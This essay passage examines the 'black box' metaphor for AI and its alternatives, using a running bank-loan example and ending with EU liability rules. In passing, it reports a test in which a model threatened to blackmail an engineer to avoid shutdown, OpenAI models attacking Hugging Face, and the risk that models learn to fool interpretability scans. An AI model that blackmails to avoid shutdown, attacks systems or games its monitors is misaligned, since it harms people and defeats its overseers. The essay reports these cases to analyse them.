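In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale added secrecy to the complaint. He used the term "black box" in two senses: a recording device and a system whose workings are a mystery. Companies and governments record people's lives in detail, but those people cannot tell how the records become credit scores or search rankings. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) credits Pasquale with popularising the concept. He argues that companies deliberately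 hide how their systems work, for example by invoking trade secrecy or burying important facts in paperwork. This account fits COMPAS better than it fits a large neural network, most of whose outputs even its developers cannot explain.

People now often use the term "black box" without specifying why a system is opaque. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, introduces the black box problem as the mystery of what happens between a model's inputs and outputs. That description would fit both a secret formula and an incomprehensible network.

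The term is still used neutrally in software testing. The Eurozine essay compares black-box testing to taking a used car for a drive instead of inspecting all its parts, although software testers make many test drives and include rare and unexpected situations. Like Ashby's engineer, they can try whatever inputs they want. A refused loan applicant can't use this method because she has only one application and one answer. This helps explain why engineers used the term without resentment, but it became a complaint when other people adopted it.

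### What the metaphor implies

Picturing a model as a box may lead people to believe that the system has a definite boundary, that something definite inside would explain it, that everyone is equally unable to see inside, and that opening it would solve the problem. These beliefs would have been mostly accurate for the engineers with the bomb-sight, although its makers knew how it worked. They are less accurate for a neural network whose developer has published the weights.

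The file of weights does have a boundary, because it contains a fixed list of numbers, but a decision can depend on things outside the file. Suppose two banks use the same published model, and it gives an applicant a score of 58 out of 100. One bank lends to anyone who scores at least 55, and the other requires 60. Only the first bank lends to her, and nobody could find the reason for the difference by studying the model. A chatbot's answers also depend on instructions and filters that a company adds to the model.

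Everyone who looks inside the box finds the same numbers, so its contents are definite in that sense. The metaphor also suggests that those numbers contain a single explanation to be found, but when Méloux and colleagues applied fairly lenient tests to one tiny network, more than 45,000 explanations passed. The Eurozine essay makes a related objection, that opening a black box doesn't make its contents known because it contains more black boxes. Even a simple program relies on libraries of code by other people, and on chips so complex that engineers need software to design them.

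A model is also more opaque to some people than to others. Anyone can download its weights, but few people can experiment on them, and researchers who have labelled many of a network's neurons know more about it than most engineers do. The term "black box" hides these differences.

The idea of a lid is the most misleading part of the metaphor in this case, because nothing covers the weights. Researchers come to understand a network piece by piece, often after long work on a single behaviour, but a lid suggests that everyone could see inside as soon as the box was opened.

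Being unable to inspect a model is different from inspecting it and not yet understanding what one sees. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, noticed speakers conflating the two at a university event in November 2026. The physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which group of experts fully understood modern AI. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands how they work. Henry, who describes himself as an armchair researcher, accepts that no one fully understands them. But he argues that "black box" is accurate only for people who send text to a model and receive text back, not for those who have its weights.

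Henry compares language models to a small worm, *C. elegans*. Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the worm does and why, but Henry thinks this does not make the worm a black box. The comparison shows that complete information can coexist with limited understanding, but not that researchers will eventually understand the models, and Henry himself doubts that people will ever understand AI perfectly. A court order can give people access to a model, but it cannot guarantee that research will explain the model by a certain date.

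### Seeing, knowing and controlling

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford call the black box an ill-fitting metaphor and consider the demand to look inside it too limited. They argue, among other things, that people may see a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers could not say precisely where the fault was, although they had full access to the system. A company can also use disclosure to hide things. If a court demands its records, it can print them all on hundreds of reams of paper and leave the other side to search for the few pages that matter. If a system keeps changing, even complete disclosure shows only what it was like at one moment.

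Ananny and Crawford also argue that people may understand a system and still be unable to change it. Exposure works by shaming those responsible, so it has little effect on companies that do not depend on the public's good opinion, such as data brokers, which trade in personal information. They also object that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. An applicant who learns exactly how her address counted against her still needs someone with the power to make the bank reconsider.

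These are good objections to relying on transparency alone, but *Seeing without knowing* concedes that people may need access to a system's code to hold it accountable. Disclosure could still help a defendant with a COMPAS score, for example. The argument also applies more to the demand to open black boxes than to calling a system a black box. Someone could call the bank's model a black box and conclude that the bank should test it more thoroughly or stop using it.

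Ananny and Crawford prefer looking across a system, at the connections between its software, staff and institutions, to looking inside any one part. This could reveal more, but it is harder to enforce. A court can order a company to hand over a file and tell whether it has complied, but it is much less clear what would count as complying with an order to show these connections.

### People and institutions outside the box

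Several researchers who study how people make and use algorithms have questioned where the box ends. The media scholar Taina Bucher titled a chapter of her 2018 book *If... Then* "Neither Black nor Box". She has studied how Facebook users learn about the site's algorithm from its effects, for instance by noticing that certain friends no longer appear in their feeds. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork among developers of music recommendation software, argued in 2019 that an algorithmic system includes the many people who keep adjusting it. A company may also run several versions at once to compare them, so two users may be using different systems.

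The sociologist Angèle Christin observed how legal professionals in the United States use risk scores and found that they often ignored the scores or worked around them. Two courts could therefore buy the same formula and treat similar defendants quite differently, depending on how seriously the judges took it, and examining the formula would not reveal this difference.

The Eurozine essay also gives an example from older technology, the largest telescope in Scotland, which is more than 50 years old and has been modified many times. Its operation depends largely on a retired computer scientist who has studied the layers of its technology in his spare time. The written records are incomplete and scattered. An inspector who took the telescope apart would miss much of the knowledge that keeps it working.

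Longo and Kudina say the metaphor assumes that whatever matters politically about an algorithm is hidden inside it, and that the algorithm is a separate thing that acts on people from outside. They call it a category mistake to look for political meaning in the code. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor to Oxford touring the colleges and libraries and then asking to see the university, as if it were one more building. Longo and Kudina think people can understand an algorithm politically without seeing its code. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have developed tactics to exploit surge pricing, the higher fares that apply when demand is strong.

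Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2024), in *Black Boxes that Curtail Human Flourishing are no Longer Available for Use*, likewise observe that people who call algorithms black boxes tend to separate them from human intervention. Hamilton describes a possible consequence in another essay for The Hedgehog Review. A Facebook user who learns that an algorithm selects her posts may start to imagine herself outside the system and change her settings to control it. The company can then design its product for such users, which makes her efforts part of a new system she does not see.

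Widening the boundary helps with questions about how people use a model, but not with questions about the model itself. The regulator will not learn from watching the loan officers whether the bank's model infers applicants' ethnicity from their other details. The charge of a category mistake is also too strong. A large negative weight on one district would be evidence of unfairness, even though the weight alone could not settle whether the bank had treated anyone unfairly. The drivers' tactics show that people can influence a system they cannot inspect, but the tactics may stop working when the company changes its software.

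The original concept of the black box includes the observer. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes an experimenter as temporarily coupling herself to the system she studies, because her actions become its inputs. The idea of an isolated box that people only observe came later.

### Mystery as an excuse

Other critics object to the impression of mystery. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, describe a way of talking about deep learning that presents it as magical and beyond current science, yet accurate enough to reveal what people are really like. They contrast this with the sociologist Max Weber's account of the modern world as disenchanted, meaning that people no longer believe in mysterious forces and think they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists of calculation, but even experts have called it magic. In a 2018 interview,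 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was still largely "a kind of magic" because nobody knew why it worked so well on real images and sounds.

One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who tried to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating website. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler model made the prediction from these numbers. It scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, while human judges scored 61 and 54 per cent. Wang and Kosinski had difficulty explaining the result, and suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive.

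Campolo and Crawford object that the high scores replaced an explanation and drew attention away from the study's data and ethics. People had posted the pictures to attract partners, so the model might have relied on grooming, expression or camera angle. Readers who accept that the model detects something people cannot are less likely to consider these ordinary possibilities.

Their larger worry is that mystery protects developers, because a company can take credit for a system's power and then claim that no one could have foreseen the harm it causes. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) similarly argues that hype allows developers to claim they have built something powerful while denying responsibility for it. It mentions that Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology announced in 2022 that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning"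 because they often mislead the public.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) criticises the reaction to a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. The company asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it emails from an engineer who planned to shut it down and seemed to be having an affair. The model threatened to blackmail him. Salvaggio regards this as the inevitable result of such a prompt, but news reports linked it to the mysterious inner workings of AI. The prompt explains much of the behaviour, since it supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail. However, it does not explain how the model got from the emails to the blackmail, so some of what the reports called mysterious was in fact unknown.

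OwnYourAI's *Beyond black boxes and the AI sublime* summarises an article by Grandinetti (2026), who wants to resist what he sees as pressure from big technology companies not to "look under the hood" and to leave decisions about AI to experts. He recommends studying algorithmic techniques, a level between the code and the general principles behind it. Someone who knows only that a bank's model learned from past borrowers' repayments can already ask how well it judges applicants like those the bank refused. The records cannot show whether those people would have repaid, so the model may have learned little about applicants like them. A journalist could raise this problem without seeing the model's weights, but might not try if she had heard that the model was incomprehensible.

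The claim that mystery excuses developers has less support. Campolo and Crawford show how people talk about deep learning, but not that any company has escaped responsibility because of such talk. Ignorance is often a poor excuse. If a company sold a drug and admitted that it did not know what the drug did to the liver, most people would blame it more, not less, when patients fell ill. A company that calls its own model a black box similarly gives people a reason to ask why it released the model.

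Calling AI mysterious can also be a way to criticize it. *Enchanted Determinism* notes that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in 1965 to attack its overconfidence. More recently, Ali Rahimi of Google used the same comparison to complain that researchers did not understand why some of their models worked.

Some critics go further and deny that there is any mystery. The subtitle of Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel's *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) is "Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism". One response to it on an Italian mailing list was that a network is the result of mathematical formulas, and anyone who runs them again will get the same result. Repeating the arithmetic does reproduce the result, but it does not explain it. Campolo and Crawford are similarly right that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, relied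 on mathematical optimisation rather than genius. This removes the magic from its famous 37th move in the second game, but does not explain why it played that move rather than another.

### Reasons to keep the term

The term "black box" is conveniently short. A more accurate description of a published network, "a model whose weights anyone can read but whose workings nobody can fully explain", is too long for headlines. The term is also correct for most people who deal with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website sees only what she typed and the reply, and a rejected applicant sees only the form she submitted and the refusal.

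The black box metaphor may also discourage unwarranted trust in a system. A doctor who hears that a diagnostic program is a black box has some reason to ask how well it has performed on patients like hers. Nobody has tested whether the term makes people more careful, and it could instead make them dismiss a program with an excellent record. But the term at least does not suggest that somebody has checked the reasoning behind each output.

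Most of the confusion comes from calling a system a "black box" without saying for whom it is one, and why. People could instead say "the vendor will not release the formula" or "the engineers cannot explain the weights", and both are short enough for a newspaper or a parliamentary debate. A legislator who hears that a vendor is withholding the formula for a bank's model has a reason to order disclosure. If she hears that the engineers cannot explain the weights, she has more reason to ask how the bank tested the model and whether it should be using the model at all.

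## Other metaphors for systems that are not understood

People who find the black box metaphor misleading have many alternatives. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI and what each brings to policymakers' attention. Maas holds that in a sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. If the purpose is to find out why a model gave a certain answer, a good metaphor helps an investigator look in the right place.

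Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan to a newly qualified nurse, and nobody at the bank can say why. The cause, which an investigator does not yet know, is a factory that opened in the nurse's district some years ago, hired many people and closed within a year. The bank's records include borrowers' addresses and time in their jobs, but not their employers. The following figures cover past borrowers from the district who had been in their jobs for less than a year when they applied.

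| | Borrowers | Defaulted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the factory | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Hired by others | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Together | 200 | 62 | 31% |

During training, the network developed a group of neurons that respond to the combination of this district and a new job, so it estimates the nurse's risk of default at 31 per cent. Her real risk is probably much closer to 5 per cent, but the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent.

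### The glass box

Thomas Fel, who studies image models, thinks of a network as a glass box. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. This metaphor is more accurate than the black box for anyone who has the network's weights.

Others use "glass box" differently. The Conversation's *What is a black box?* uses it for a system whose algorithms, training data and model anyone can inspect, although researchers sometimes still call parts of such a system a black box. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), who released the InterpretML software package, apply "glassbox" to models designed to be readable, such as rule lists. The bank's network is a glass box to its own engineers in Fel's sense. It would become one in The Conversation's sense if the bank published its algorithms, training data and model, but it could never be one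 in the InterpretML sense.

The metaphor therefore suggests two remedies, full disclosure and simpler models. An investigator who wants disclosure can ask the bank for its files. The weights alone will not help her much, but the training records might. If she prefers simple models, she can fit a short list of rules to the same records. She may find a rule that refuses people from this district with new jobs, which would let her see the problem in seconds. However, the list would still refuse the nurse, because it was fitted to the same 200 borrowers. Its rules might also differ from what led the network to refuse her.

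The term "glass box" is also misleading because it makes a trained network sound easier to understand than it is, unless the speaker adds, as Fel does, that the contents still have to be deciphered. Seeing inside a clock in a glass case is enough for a visitor who already knows what a clock is for and roughly what its wheels do. Nobody has similar knowledge of a trained network.

### The compiled program

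Another metaphor compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first people to study the internals of networks systematically, wrote in a 2022 essay that researchers try to reverse-engineer networks "similar to how one might reverse engineer a compiled binary computer program". Programmers write source code in a language with meaningful names and comments. A program called a compiler translates this code into a binary, a long string of machine instructions, and usually drops the names and comments. Security experts who capture a computer virus normally have only the binary, but they can often work out what the virus does.

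In Olah's comparison, a network's weights correspond to the binary, and the activity of its neurons corresponds to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Both the network and the program are complete and exact, but very hard to read. An engineer can pause either one at any step, change a value and see the effect on the result. The metaphor also encourages a high standard of explanation, since an expert who understands a binary can predict what it will do with a new input.

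In the nurse's case, an investigator following this metaphor would examine the calculation itself. She would work backwards from the output of 31 per cent and find the neurons for the district and the new job. If suppressing them lowered the nurse's estimated risk to, say, 8 per cent, that would show that they caused the refusal. She would then know how the network computed its answer, but she would not find the factory anywhere in the weights. With an ordinary program, she could look for the programmer's comment or ask him why he included such a rule.

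The main weakness of the binary metaphor is that it implies a readable original. A binary is hard to read because a compiler removed information that somebody once wrote down, but nobody ever wrote source code for a trained network, so there is none to recover. If two experts reconstruct different source code from the same binary, the original programmer can say which version is closer. Competing accounts of the same network, such as the many that Méloux and colleagues found for tiny networks, cannot be settled this way.

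Someone who takes the metaphor too literally may also look for the tidy subroutines that programmers write. This matters less because networks do have some regular structure of their own. Image models trained separately by different teams often develop similar detectors for edges and curves, so experience with one network can help researchers understand another.

### Grown organisms, microscopes and brain scans

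Olah is also the source of an almost opposite metaphor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Olah is fond of saying AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener chooses the species, provides water and light, and puts up a trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant. Developers similarly set the conditions for training, from which the model's mechanisms emerge. By October 2026 the comparison was so common that Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called it a truism, though he considered it true.

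The biological metaphor describes the origin of the weights better than the comparison to a compiled program does. It also suggests studying models the way biologists study organisms. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared their tool for tracing a model's calculations to a microscope. They argued that training produces intricate models through a simple process, much as evolution produces intricate organisms. Joshua Batson, who works on the same research, called it "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike maths or physics, according to Futurism.

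A biologist expects to find mechanisms that no engineer would have chosen. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes how Anthropic researchers found that a model used different internal mechanisms for the true statement "bananas are yellow" and the false statement "bananas are red", where an engineer might assume that it checks both against the same stored fact. This may help explain why models contradict themselves. Protocolized's *The Crooked Timber of AI* makes a similar distinction between inventions, which people can understand by reflecting on them and building models of them, and discoveries, which they have to explore. Explorers can also see what they expect to see, like Columbus, who died believing that he had found a new route to Asia.

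An investigator with this outlook would collect several hundred refusals and look for patterns before turning to the nurse, as a field biologist studies a population before dissecting one animal. She might notice that the bank refuses people with new jobs in one district and accepts similar people in the next. If the bank had saved copies of the network during training, she could find out when the difference first appeared. She would then recommend that the bank keep monitoring its refusals, because a system nobody designed may have other oddities nobody has thought to look for.

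The word "grown" is inaccurate if taken literally. Developers normally fix the number of weights before training, and training changes only their values. Developers can also copy a network exactly, return it to an earlier state and repeat its training with one change, which no gardener can do with a plant. By contrast, *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) claims that AI is alive by any working definition based on biology. Even if that were true, it would not help the investigator explain the refusal.

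Amodei's favourite comparison is medical. He wants an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan it again, as doctors do with a patient. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this level within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Ball imagines a near-perfect scan that runs continuously while people use a model.

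Doctors cannot easily open the brain, and scanners give a blurred picture of it. Researchers on artificial networks have the opposite problem, which the computer scientist David Bau calls "an embarrassment of data" in Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. A neuroscientist may need five years to study a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes but then has to make sense of them.

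The computer scientist lacks the radiologist's knowledge. A radiologist can recognise a tumour because medicine has collected scans of many healthy and sick people and checked them against operations and autopsies. No comparable reference collection exists for language models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

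Unlike a tumour, a model may also adapt to the scan. If developers train a model until its scan looks clean, it may learn to produce clean scans while keeping the fault. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges this tension and suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. The company also reports partial success in reducing hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. It used a detector to reward the model for avoiding them, but ran the detector on a copy of the model that training could not change. The detector still worked on the model after training.

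A more general drawback of comparing a network with a brain is that brains are not fully understood either. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares a language model to the human brain, which it says neuroscientists are nowhere near decoding. The comparison conveys the size of the problem but does not explain how the model works. In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, Mishra and Henriksen (2026) observe that people used to explain the mind by comparing it with machines they understood, such as clocks and telegraphs, and now explain a machine by comparing it with the mind. Nobody fully understands how minds work, but everyone knows what it is like to have one, and Mishra and Henriksen argue that this familiarity gives people an unearned feeling of understanding AI.

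### The alien and the masked monster

At the end of 2022, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest posted two drawings of a shoggoth, a monster with many eyes and tentacles. Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which they are a race of shapeless servants that rebels against its makers. The first drawing represented GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The second showed the monster holding up a small smiling mask, and represented the same model after further training based on people's ratings of its answers. TetraspaceWest told the *New York Times* in 2023 that the shoggoth represents something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand". In Maas's table, the alien metaphor draws attention to AI's inhumanity and incomprehensibility, and to deception in its interactions with people.

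As the drawing suggests, a chatbot's manners are weak evidence about the rest of the model. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then use a much smaller amount of training to make it a polite assistant. The effects of this second stage can be easy to disturb. Jeffrey describes research at OpenAI in which a model was given further training only in writing insecure computer code. Some versions then became toxic or sarcastic and gave harmful advice on other subjects.

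It is doubtful that a language model has a real face behind the mask. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a sermon, a recipe or a threat, depending on how the text begins, and none of these is more truly its own voice than the others. Later training usually changes weights throughout the network rather than adding a thin layer on top of an unchanged creature. The model is also not entirely alien, since it learned from human writing. Even AlphaZero, which trained without any human games, learned many human chess concepts.

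The bank's network has no face, because it only produces a number. However, the bank might use a chatbot to write its letters, and the chatbot might politely tell the nurse that her employment history was too short. An investigator thinking of the shoggoth will ignore the letter's tone and test its content. She resubmits the application with the same employment history but an address in another district, and the network approves it. The letter was therefore misleading, although the employment history did play a part. More generally, an investigator guided by the metaphor will try to provoke a system into bad behaviour and give it little credit for behaving well in ordinary use.

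### The parrot and the mirror

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper mainly concerned the risks of ever larger models. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists among these risks environmental and financial costs, text that misleads people, and datasets full of dominant viewpoints "& worse" with little or no documentation.

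The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror in *The AI Mirror* (2024). In her view, a model's humanlike answers reflect the human data it was trained on and have no mind behind them, just as a person's reflection in a bathroom mirror is not a second person.

Both metaphors direct attention to the training data. Salvaggio writes in his newsletter, "We know why they write the text they do: it's the data," though he adds that the precise mechanism is unknown. Examining the data helps explain why training produced a particular model, which is often the most important question. In the nurse's case, the investigator goes straight to the records, sees that 62 of 200 similar borrowers defaulted, asks a long-serving employee what happened in that district, and hears about the factory. The other metaphors would not lead her to this explanation as quickly. She still needs to test the network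 to confirm that it relied on this pattern, because the records contain many others.

The parrot metaphor is a poor description of how a model uses its data. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, did more than repeat its data when it used two paths to add 36 and 59. Bender and colleagues could reply that a model can calculate without understanding what numbers mean. That is a fair defence of their claim about meaning, but the word "parrot" tends to make people think of repetition. People have also asked how anyone can know that humans aren't stochastic parrots too. In her slides, Bender follows this question with definitions of dehumanisation.

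The mirror metaphor suggests a faithful image, but the bank's decisions distort the records. Among past borrowers from the district with new jobs, 69 per cent repaid their loans. The bank now refuses all such applicants because the network gives each of them a risk of 31 per cent, which is above the limit of 20 per cent. It therefore treats a moderate difference in the data as an absolute one. Maas notes that the metaphor may also imply that any bias comes from society rather than from the technology. However, society did not set the limit or leave employers out of the records.

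Mishra and Henriksen place the parrot and the shoggoth at the same level on a scale of metaphors that runs from calculators to gods. But an investigator who expects a parrot will see little point in studying the network's internals, while one who expects a shoggoth will think the internals are what she should worry about.

### The early steam engine

Amodei describes the lack of understanding of AI as essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Ball disagrees. In the essay where he calls networks "grown", he writes that "for a long time, we only understood that steam engines worked". Efforts to understand them eventually led to thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, and he presents research on the internals of networks as a similar pursuit. thezvi lists Ball's affiliation as OpenAI, so Ball may have an interest in making the present situation look normal. But he also calls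 interpretability "very far from being solved" and quotes Olah's warning that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The history supports Ball up to a point. Howes, who has written about the origins of steam power, explains that people were developing devices that used steam and heat long before scientists of the seventeenth century discovered the true nature of vacuums and air pressure. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the analysis that led to thermodynamics in 1824, more than a century later. In modern terms, he had found the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

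maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. An engine with steam at 150 °C (423 K) that gives off its waste heat at 40 °C (313 K) can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26 per cent, of its heat into work. Engineers had improved their machines for generations without knowing this limit existed.

However, these engineers lacked a different kind of knowledge than the bank's engineers do. A steam engine's builder knew what every piston and valve was for, because he had put it there, but he lacked the general theory. The bank's engineers know the general procedure that trained their network, but not what its parts do. A theory like Carnot's would not necessarily help them. His formula covers all engines and cannot explain why a particular boiler burst. A comparable theory of networks might predict how many features a network of a given size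 can hold without explaining the nurse's case.

The metaphor also makes progress look inevitable, partly because people remember the puzzles that science solved. Others, such as how lithium works, remain unsolved. Even a successful theory may not prevent accidents. In 1865, when thermodynamics was well established, boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died.

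Until there is a theory, it is sensible to measure performance and leave a margin for error. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall could read published figures on how much water each engine raised for a given amount of coal, and owners of poor engines could see that they were wasting fuel. An investigator would likewise start with the network's results. The bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so she might persuade it to lend to 60 people like the nurse. About 19 of them would default if the network's estimate were right, but only about 3 if their real risk were 5 per cent. If only about 3 defaulted, the bank would know that the network was wrong about this group, even if it never found out about the factory.

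### Whether "grown" excuses developers

Some critics think these metaphors make it too easy for companies to avoid blame. In *The System From Nowhere*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio criticizes treating AI as a force that emerges spontaneously, because this hides the people who produce it. His main example is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. News outlets ran headlines saying the models had gone rogue. Salvaggio objects that OpenAI had trained a model to find weaknesses in software, removed its cybersecurity safeguards and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. He thinks people should ask "what human decisions optimized the model to do that?"

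Salvaggio takes a second example from a petition by AI executives and developers. One of them wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would be "advancing itself" beyond their control in two years or four. Salvaggio points out that the people who wrote such things were also gathering the data, choosing the goals and running the training.

Others share his concern. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that describing AI in human terms can make developers and the organisations that use it seem less responsible for what it does. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that AI is a tool built by people with clear interests, and that humanising it helps them dodge responsibility. According to *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued at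 a 2026 conference that the industry seems to deliberately blur the line between what nobody can know about AI and what companies do know.

Defenders of "grown" reply that the word is accurate because nobody chose the individual weights, and even Salvaggio accepts that the precise mechanism is unknown. Some people who use the word also draw conclusions from it that would hardly suit a company looking for an excuse. Nate Soares, who campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, prefers the phrase "grown, not crafted". You On AI's *Grown, Not Crafted* explains his reasoning: when such a system misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may only make the fault harder to see, so developers cannot ensure that a powerful system has the goals they intend. Amodei, who also uses the metaphor, calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how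 such powerful systems work.

"Grown" also differs from the language that Brookings and Wasserziehr criticise. A headline about a model that "went rogue" presents the model as the culprit. If a plant grew over a neighbour's window, few people would blame the plant, and most would ask who had planted it there.

Goodfire's essay treats control over a model's growth as a matter of degree, which complicates the dispute. It describes current training as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust their methods and try again. The company hopes to choose what a model learns from each example. If the training text contains correct arithmetic in the style of a pirate, for instance, the model learns both the arithmetic and the style. Blocking the style does not work, because the model learns it another way, but Goodfire claims to have methods that can separate the two. It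 likens the advance to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. So far, its techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. If they improve, developers will find it harder to claim that they could not have controlled what their models learned.

A dog breeder does not design dogs' brains, but one who chooses the most aggressive animals in every generation is still responsible when one of them bites. Critics are right to ask about similar choices in building and using a model, although defenders are right that a list of them would not explain exactly how the model came to act as it did. The bank did not choose the neurons that led it to refuse the nurse, but it did choose to train the network on records that left out borrowers' employers, to set the limit at 20 per cent, and to start using the network without checking how it treated people with new jobs.

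## How law and regulation respond to opacity

Lawmakers and judges have responded to opaque systems mainly by demanding disclosure, explanations of decisions, logs, and tests or audits. Hardly any of their rules require anyone to understand how a model works. The phrase "black box" appears in several of the documents behind these rules, but it seldom affects what the rules require.

### How metaphors enter policy

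In a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors can influence how a society deals with a new technology. Metaphors can affect what engineers build, which academics study its effects, which problems politicians take up, how policymakers frame possible solutions, and how legislators and judges fit the technology into the law.

Electric cars are his example of the earliest stage. When General Motors cancelled its EV1 model, describing such cars as computers on wheels reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested. At the policymaking stage, different metaphors for the same thing support different rules. Comparing data to oil suggests a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it. Comparing it to sunlight suggests a public resource that everyone should share, and comparing it to labour suggests that companies owe something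 to the people who produce it.

Metaphors may matter most in court, because judges often decide new cases by analogy with old ones. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that contain compressed copies of the training pictures. Others answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. This comparison would make copyright infringement harder to prove. Analogies may also matter for chatbots in the US, where the law protects online services from liability for content their users create. A company whose chatbot makes false statements might share this protection if judges compare the chatbot to a search engine, but not if they regard the company as a provider of the content.

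The evidence for these influences is uneven. A metaphor could plausibly decide the chatbot cases, since the two categories have different legal consequences. Another of Maas's examples is that the American military expanded its role in computer security because people called the internet "cyberspace". This is harder to show, because attacks on computers were a real threat under any name. He also cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but later, larger experiments supported its findings only weakly.

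The black box metaphor draws policymakers' attention to opacity, loss of control and lack of accountability. It may also hide the human decisions behind a system and make the system seem impossible to change. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts the black box with the organism, a metaphor that presents an AI system's behaviour as something people can discover and explain.

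One can test whether a metaphor shaped a rule by deleting it and checking whether the rule still requires the same thing. If it does, the metaphor is only decorative in the text, though it may have influenced the drafters earlier. Boucher (2021), in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, gives an example of this earlier influence. The first draft of the EU's AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning and statistics, so the definition did not rely on the metaphor of intelligence. But Boucher thinks that only the power of this metaphor explains why officials put such different techniques into one law.

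### The "black box effect" in European proposals

In its 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, the European Commission listed "opacity ('black box-effect')" among the characteristics of AI that can make existing law hard to enforce. It warned that officials and affected people might be unable to check how someone had used AI to reach a decision, and therefore whether the decision was lawful. This argument does not depend on the black box metaphor, and the White Paper did not distinguish between models that a company keeps secret and models that nobody understands.

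The term "black box" also appears in the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal to help people harmed by AI systems. In most European countries, a victim who claims compensation has to prove that someone was at fault and that this fault caused the damage. The Commission warned in its explanatory memorandum that the "black box" effect could make this difficult or prohibitively expensive to prove. The text of the proposed law does not use the metaphor. Its third recital, reproduced in the European Commission's *EU AI Liability Directive*, refers to "opacity, autonomous behaviour and complexity".

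The proposal would have changed what victims had to prove. Suppose a company sells a security robot without running the tests the law requires, and the robot mistakes a visitor for an intruder and injures her. The visitor can show that the company skipped the tests, but to show that this caused the mistake, she might have to explain what happened inside the robot's neural network. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed the causal link if it was reasonably likely, and the company could then have tried to disprove it. The Commission decided against fully reversing the burden of proof because it feared that greater liability would discourage innovation.

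The proposal would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it did not rely on opening the black box. The presumption would have worked even if no expert could understand what the company disclosed. It would have left the model as opaque as before and moved part of the burden of that opacity from the victim to the company.

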